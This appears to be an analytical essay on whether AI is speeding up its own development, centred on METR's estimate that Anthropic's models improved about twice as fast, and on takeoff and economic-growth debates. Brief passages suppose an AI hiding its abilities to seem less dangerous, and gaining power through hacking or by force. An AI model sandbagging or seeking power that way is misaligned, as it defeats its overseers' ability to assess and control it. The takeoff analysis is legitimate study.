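METR estimated that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused most of the change. If so, AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Hanson doubted it would, though over months rather than the weeks or hours of Yudkowsky's scenario. Other figures for automation are often much larger because they measure how much work AI does or how productive researchers feel, not how quickly the models improve.

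### How a large share becomes a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go to writing code and 60 to choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI takes over 80% of the coding and does it instantly, the project still takes 68 hours. Researchers can then finish about 1.5 times as many projects in the same time. If half of a company's progress comes from using more chips, which faster researchers do not affect, its models improve only about 1.24 times as fast.

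In a more generous calculation, a METR researcher assumed that people spent half their time on code before they had AI, and now produce eight times as much code but no more of anything else (METR, 2026). If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, their total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up the less important code, and could fall further if AI writes longer programs than people would for the same job.

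### The companies' own figures

Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, pointed out that coding is only one part of AI research, and that employees spend less of their time on it as AI takes it over. The share of code that AI writes can therefore approach 100% while the slower parts of the work hardly change.

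On a broader index that Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. That forecast assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those already automated, which is doubtful if AI took over the easiest work first.

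OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Its next goal is an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

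Both companies measured themselves, and both benefit if investors believe that their models can do research. In November Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest public share sale in history, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The figures are still useful for tracking one company over time, as long as it doesn't change its definitions.

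The largest estimates come from informal polls of Anthropic staff. Those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company.

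Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, explained what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he compared it to a company whose technical employees had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

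### Tests and surveys of people using AI

Controlled experiments found much smaller gains than the polls, though they tested older models. In early 2025, METR found that open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit. METR thought the real gain could be much larger, because the experiment may have missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI helped most.

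The first study is a good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed, but it is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In a survey by METR (2026), people typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They put the figure for value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Value may have risen less than speed partly because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before.

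Writing code for a study is also easier to automate than deciding what the study shows. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

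An AI that still fails at whole projects can speed up research. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

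The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to public tests than its rivals' models are.

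The doubling surprised METR's team, which had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to prevent a large acceleration unless some other input grew remarkably fast. The team was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster.

Leading developers' effective compute, which combines training compute and efficiency, has recently grown about 15-fold a year. Test scores tend to rise steadily when effective compute grows by a constant factor, so doubling their pace would take growth of 225-fold (15 × 15) a year. If Anthropic's training compute still grew only fivefold, better methods would have had to raise efficiency 45-fold a year instead of threefold. This calculation is rough, since it uses figures for the whole industry and leaves out some sources of progress, such as better practice tasks for training. Still, either Anthropic's research improved enormously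 or the index exaggerates how much its models improved.

Hanson had mentioned two ways the index could mislead, a one-time jump and training for the tests. The data on public models look like a one-time jump, because they show a large gain when Claude Mythos Preview came out in April and otherwise progress at about the old rate. But METR also saw scores for three unreleased models, whose training had finished between July and October. When METR included them, the faster progress seemed to continue after Mythos, which makes a single jump less likely.

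Training for the tests is harder to rule out. AECI consists of tasks that a computer or language model can grade, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train on. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. METR also thought it might be underestimating the change, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated the models' real-world effect.

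### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, according to the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. It based the guess partly on ruling out faster growth in compute, and partly on interviews and surveys that were consistent with AI doubling the pace. It also thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic credited human research for the jump that came with Mythos.

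Progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which were mostly a human invention. After the release of Mythos, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. A new training method that people found in 2025 could therefore explain part of what METR saw. The 80% figure is an informed guess by people who had unusually good access, and nobody has tested it by taking AI away from some of Anthropic's teams.

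Anthropic's own statements were more cautious than METR's. The company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with a private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two. It thought the true figure was more likely to be below this estimate than above it, but might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

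The system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September found no sustained doubling and put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, public version, August | Less than 2 times |
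| Anthropic's risk report, private version, August | Just under 2 times, possibly more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These estimates conflict less than the headlines suggested. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic could then write that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, and METR that the pace had doubled, and both would be correct.

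METR objected that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, and wrote that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Cotra, who works at METR, read the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

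Hanson expected the owners of profitable AIs to test them closely and notice radical changes. Anthropic did notice this change and invited outsiders to examine it. But its public account was more reassuring than its private one, so close monitoring by the owner does not guarantee that anyone else gets an accurate warning.

### The missing evidence

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Even METR's researchers, who had the full evidence, disagreed about how to interpret it.

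Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

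His explanation gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether a takeoff would be local. If the details would help other companies, the methods behind the speed-up are easy enough to copy, as Hanson expected. But Anthropic is keeping the details private, as Yudkowsky thought a leading project would.

### Whether the speed-up will keep growing

After a single doubling of the pace, Anthropic's models might continue to improve at twice the old rate, or the pace might keep doubling, with each doubling coming sooner than the last. Only the second case would be a runaway process, and one year of data with an uncertain starting point is not enough to tell which is happening.

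METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration because it had found no strong diminishing returns. Naam had estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which makes further acceleration seem less likely. He based this partly on seeing no sign that AI progress was speeding up, and METR's report two months later weakens that reason considerably. His other reasons still hold: AI could complete only short tasks at OpenAI, and each gain was taking more resources than the last.

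The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research would follow the same path as mathematics. In the passage quoted on Noahpinion, he recalled that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and claimed that one had recently taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous questions in mathematics. He thought AI succeeded at such problems by being very persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He argued that the same strengths help in AI research, where AIs can also practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He estimated that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

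Mathematics is a fair comparison for the parts of AI research that take little compute to test, such as making a program run faster. But testing a new training method may take thousands of chips for weeks, so a shortage of compute could hold back even Patel's tireless researchers. Someone must also decide which questions to use the chips for, and in METR's tests from the same month, models still seemed weak at tasks requiring judgement.

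In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed raised a different objection, that an AI could take over AI research completely and still not become good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people aim at it directly. An AI shut inside a data centre could keep raising its scores on the available tests without learning to run a large company or win an election. Reed noted that human programmers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test.

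Reed argued that models become good at what they can practise, and that most jobs produce little material to practise on. Programmers have published enormous amounts of finished code, but people who negotiate deals or manage factories mostly leave descriptions of their work, not a record of each step. Learning more from less data wouldn't help where the data don't exist. A simulation couldn't supply all the missing data either, because some information, such as what customers will pay for, appears only when people make real choices. Reed credited that idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

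This is close to Hanson's argument against self-sufficient projects. If Reed is right, a developer can make its AI broadly capable only by deploying it throughout the economy, so the developer depends on customers who can see what the AI does and may also buy from competitors. METR's evidence is compatible with Reed's view because METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks.

Reed described some of his claims as speculative, and a general method of learning from experience could defeat his argument. He doubted that AIs could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But millions of people already use large developers' models, and they could supply many of these problems. An AI might also gain dangerous power without becoming good at everything. For example, hacking is easier to practise inside a data centre than management.

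### What neither man expected

Yudkowsky was right that AI would feed back into its own development in a way earlier tools had not. The acceleration at Anthropic, if real, also appeared at one company before it showed in public models. But the work depended on human researchers, large numbers of chips and income from customers, and the doubling took about a year. Those features fit Hanson's picture of an industry much better than they fit a program improving itself in a basement.

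Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described the way people and AI now share research work. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Yudkowsky had expected little from tools that left the hard thinking to people, and Hanson had expected the gains from better tools to run out quickly. If METR is right, an assistant that leaves much of the hard thinking to people can double the pace of a leading laboratory, and the gains have lasted for at least several months.

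The effect on competition depends on whether rivals have sped up too. If Anthropic alone moved at twice its rivals' pace and they copied nothing from it, its lead would grow by a month every month. A seven-week lead would become more than seven months after half a year. If every leading developer had doubled its pace, the lead would stay at seven weeks, though each week would contain twice as much progress. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so outsiders do not know which case is closer to the truth.

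## Whether the wider economy is speeding up first

Even if every leading developer had doubled the pace of its research, people outside the industry might have noticed little change. Hanson and Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before any one system was strong enough to dominate it, so governments would have years of warning from unusual growth. Yudkowsky thought the economy might look almost normal until the decisive jump, in which case governments that waited for unusual growth would act too late.

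Growth might stay low partly because regulators keep useful systems off the market, as Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten adds that an AI hiding its abilities would produce less than it could, so it would add less to growth just when it was most dangerous.

### Output growth so far

World output grew by 3.5% in 2025. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). These rates are far below those in Christiano's test, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

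| | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| United States, IMF forecast for 2026 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| World, IMF forecast for 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| United States, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Christiano's eight-year doubling | 9.1% | 8 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |

At 3.1% a year, output rises by 13% in four years, whereas the test requires 100%.

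The American economy sped up during the summer. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, the fastest in three years, after rates of 2.1% and 2.2% in the first two quarters. An annual rate of 4.3% means growth of 1.1% over the three months. The first estimate of the annual rate was only 3.4%. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the higher estimate to consumer spending and to business investment, mostly in AI. Companies increased their spending on equipment at an annual rate of 21.8%. But according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the revision came largely from new figures for software prices, and the government may revise the number again on 23 December.

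Much of AI's effect on output so far comes from building data centres. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. If world output is roughly $120 trillion a year, that increase equals about 0.3% of a quarter's output. The effect on real growth would be smaller if some of the increase reflected higher prices. Some of the gain also appears outside the country that pays. Statisticians subtract imported chips when they calculate American output, as Zahn explains in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*. The IMF raised its forecasts for hardware suppliers such as South Korea and Malaysia. However, 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in April.

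A construction boom is different from the growth Hanson and Christiano predicted, which would come from machines doing people's work. The boom would end if investors stopped paying for it, and the IMF listed a collapse in AI investment among the main risks to its forecast.

### How late the warning could come

Ordinary growth today does not rule out Christiano's prediction, even if the change is only a few years away. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI can replace people in any job, so total output is human output plus AI output. AI output triples every year. The table holds human output constant at 100 for simplicity.

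| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference, so this economy passes Christiano's test. The warning would be real but short, because growth in year 1 is hard to distinguish from a good ordinary year and the first one-year doubling ends only four years later.

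A slightly faster rise would fail the test. If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI was producing half as much as people. Over the four years before that, total output would have grown by only about 50%. The result therefore depends on whether AI output grows faster than about threefold a year, at least while AI can replace people so easily.

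### Revenue and use

AI companies' revenue is the nearest available measure of AI output, though a poor one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion for July to September, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. The figure comes from the company's share-sale filing, and quarterly results in such filings are normally unaudited. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year before.

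The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so adding the figures gives only a rough total. Together they earned about $27 billion in the quarter, more than five times as much as a year earlier. At that rate they would earn $108 billion in a year, which is less than a thousandth of world output.

If AI output kept growing fivefold a year until it rivalled human output, the world would fail Christiano's test under the simple model. But growth has already slowed. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

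Revenue can also understate how much people use AI, because prices are falling. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue also doesn't measure the value of what customers produce with the models, which may be much more or less than they paid.

AI use is spreading slowly among firms, but some firms are quickly spending more on it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in the Census Bureau's survey. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.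 A survey would miss most of this change if it counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends $10 million a year.

Higher spending does not guarantee that customers produce more. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software had risen by only 30%, and downloads had not risen to match.

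### Why capability may outrun output

Slow adoption is one explanation for the gap between what AI can do and what the economy produces. Noahpinion argues that a technology usually has little effect until it is useful enough to be worth adopting. Productivity in that use then rises quickly but soon stops rising. The essay cites studies that found this pattern in electrification and computer-controlled machines. Steady progress in AI could therefore produce uneven growth, depending on how many industries start to find it worth adopting at the same time. If many did so within a year or two, output might accelerate suddenly even though no AI system had suddenly improved.

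Bottlenecks in other work explain the software results better than slow adoption does, since those programmers were already using AI. By the same arithmetic as for AI research, if coding takes 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by only 30%. To gain much more from AI, these programmers would need it to also decide what to build, test it with users and persuade people to download it.

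The same limit applies to the whole economy. Imagine that half of all spending goes on things AI can make ten times as cheaply, and that people keep buying everything in the same proportions. Output could rise by about 82%. If AI instead made those things 10,000 times as cheaply, output could only double, because the other half would cost as much as before. That further thousandfold improvement in AI's productivity would add just 10% to output, so it would be hard to tell from growth statistics whether an AI was very useful or far more capable than that.

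This brings the bottleneck explanation close to Yudkowsky's view that capability can run far ahead of the economy. The order of events also gives that view some support. In a year when the world economy grew at an ordinary pace, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research early, because they know the tools best and don't need anyone's permission to use them.

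But a gap between what AI can do and what it adds to economic output is weak evidence that a decisive jump is coming. Electric motors and computers also took years to raise productivity. Slow adoption and bottlenecks are enough to explain the present figures, especially while models do poorly at work that requires judgement. The gap does reduce confidence that faster economic growth would give a useful warning. An AI good at hacking or weapons research could become dangerous while a lack of permits, factories or good management still held back most of the economy.

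### From the basement to the largest companies

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a small team that started with a tiny share of the world's resources. The companies now building AI have far more. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion or so of capital spending for 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the total at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October, after Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late. The total could reach $828 billion with a fifth company included, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Some of this spending is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

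The four companies' plans amount to about 0.6% of world output. The table compares them with a ten-person team that spends $2 million a year, and shows how many times each sum would have to double to equal world output. Revenue and capital spending measure different things, so the comparison is only rough.

| Project | Money per year | Share of world output | Doublings to equal the world |
|---|---|---|---|
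| Imaginary ten-person team | $2 million | One part in 60 million | 26 |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 0.06% | 11 |
| Amazon's planned capital spending | $220 billion | 0.2% | 9 |
| Planned spending of all four companies | $720–740 billion | 0.6% | 7 |

This spending is strong evidence against a takeoff from a basement. Companies facing intense competition would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and buildings if they knew how to get the same result from a few desktops. A small team that found a way would still face rivals with far more hardware.

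Anthropic resembles the small project in its headcount, which was about 5,300 at the end of September and tiny beside the industries its models might change. But it had also committed to spending about $895 billion, or roughly $170 million per employee, almost all of it on computing. Its suppliers include Amazon and Google, which also sell their own AI. Renting extra capacity at short notice was so expensive that it helped push the company from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

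A company in this position depends on others in the way Hanson expected. It needs customers to pay for the next model, suppliers to deliver the chips and investors to cover the costs that revenue doesn't. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale, the largest ever, and had to publish its accounts to do so. OpenAI has committed to buying around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, so companies such as Oracle and Nvidia also depend on it. Even the largest firms can no longer pay for all their building out of profits. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and in late October investors sold technology stocks heavily in response to the spending.

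Yet the same spending makes it easier to imagine one very large firm becoming dominant. Amazon's planned spending would have to double nine times to equal world output, compared with 26 times for the ten-person team. Such a firm could also use long contracts for chips and electricity to keep capacity from its competitors. It would not have to hide its chip purchases, because everyone already expects them to be enormous. Outsiders can learn from its published accounts how much it spends, but not what its unreleased models can do.

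Nine doublings amount to more than a 500-fold increase, and a company that needs new data centres for each doubling cannot complete all nine in weeks. It would also need its suppliers and investors to keep supporting it as it outgrew them, unless its AI could replace them or take what it needed by force.
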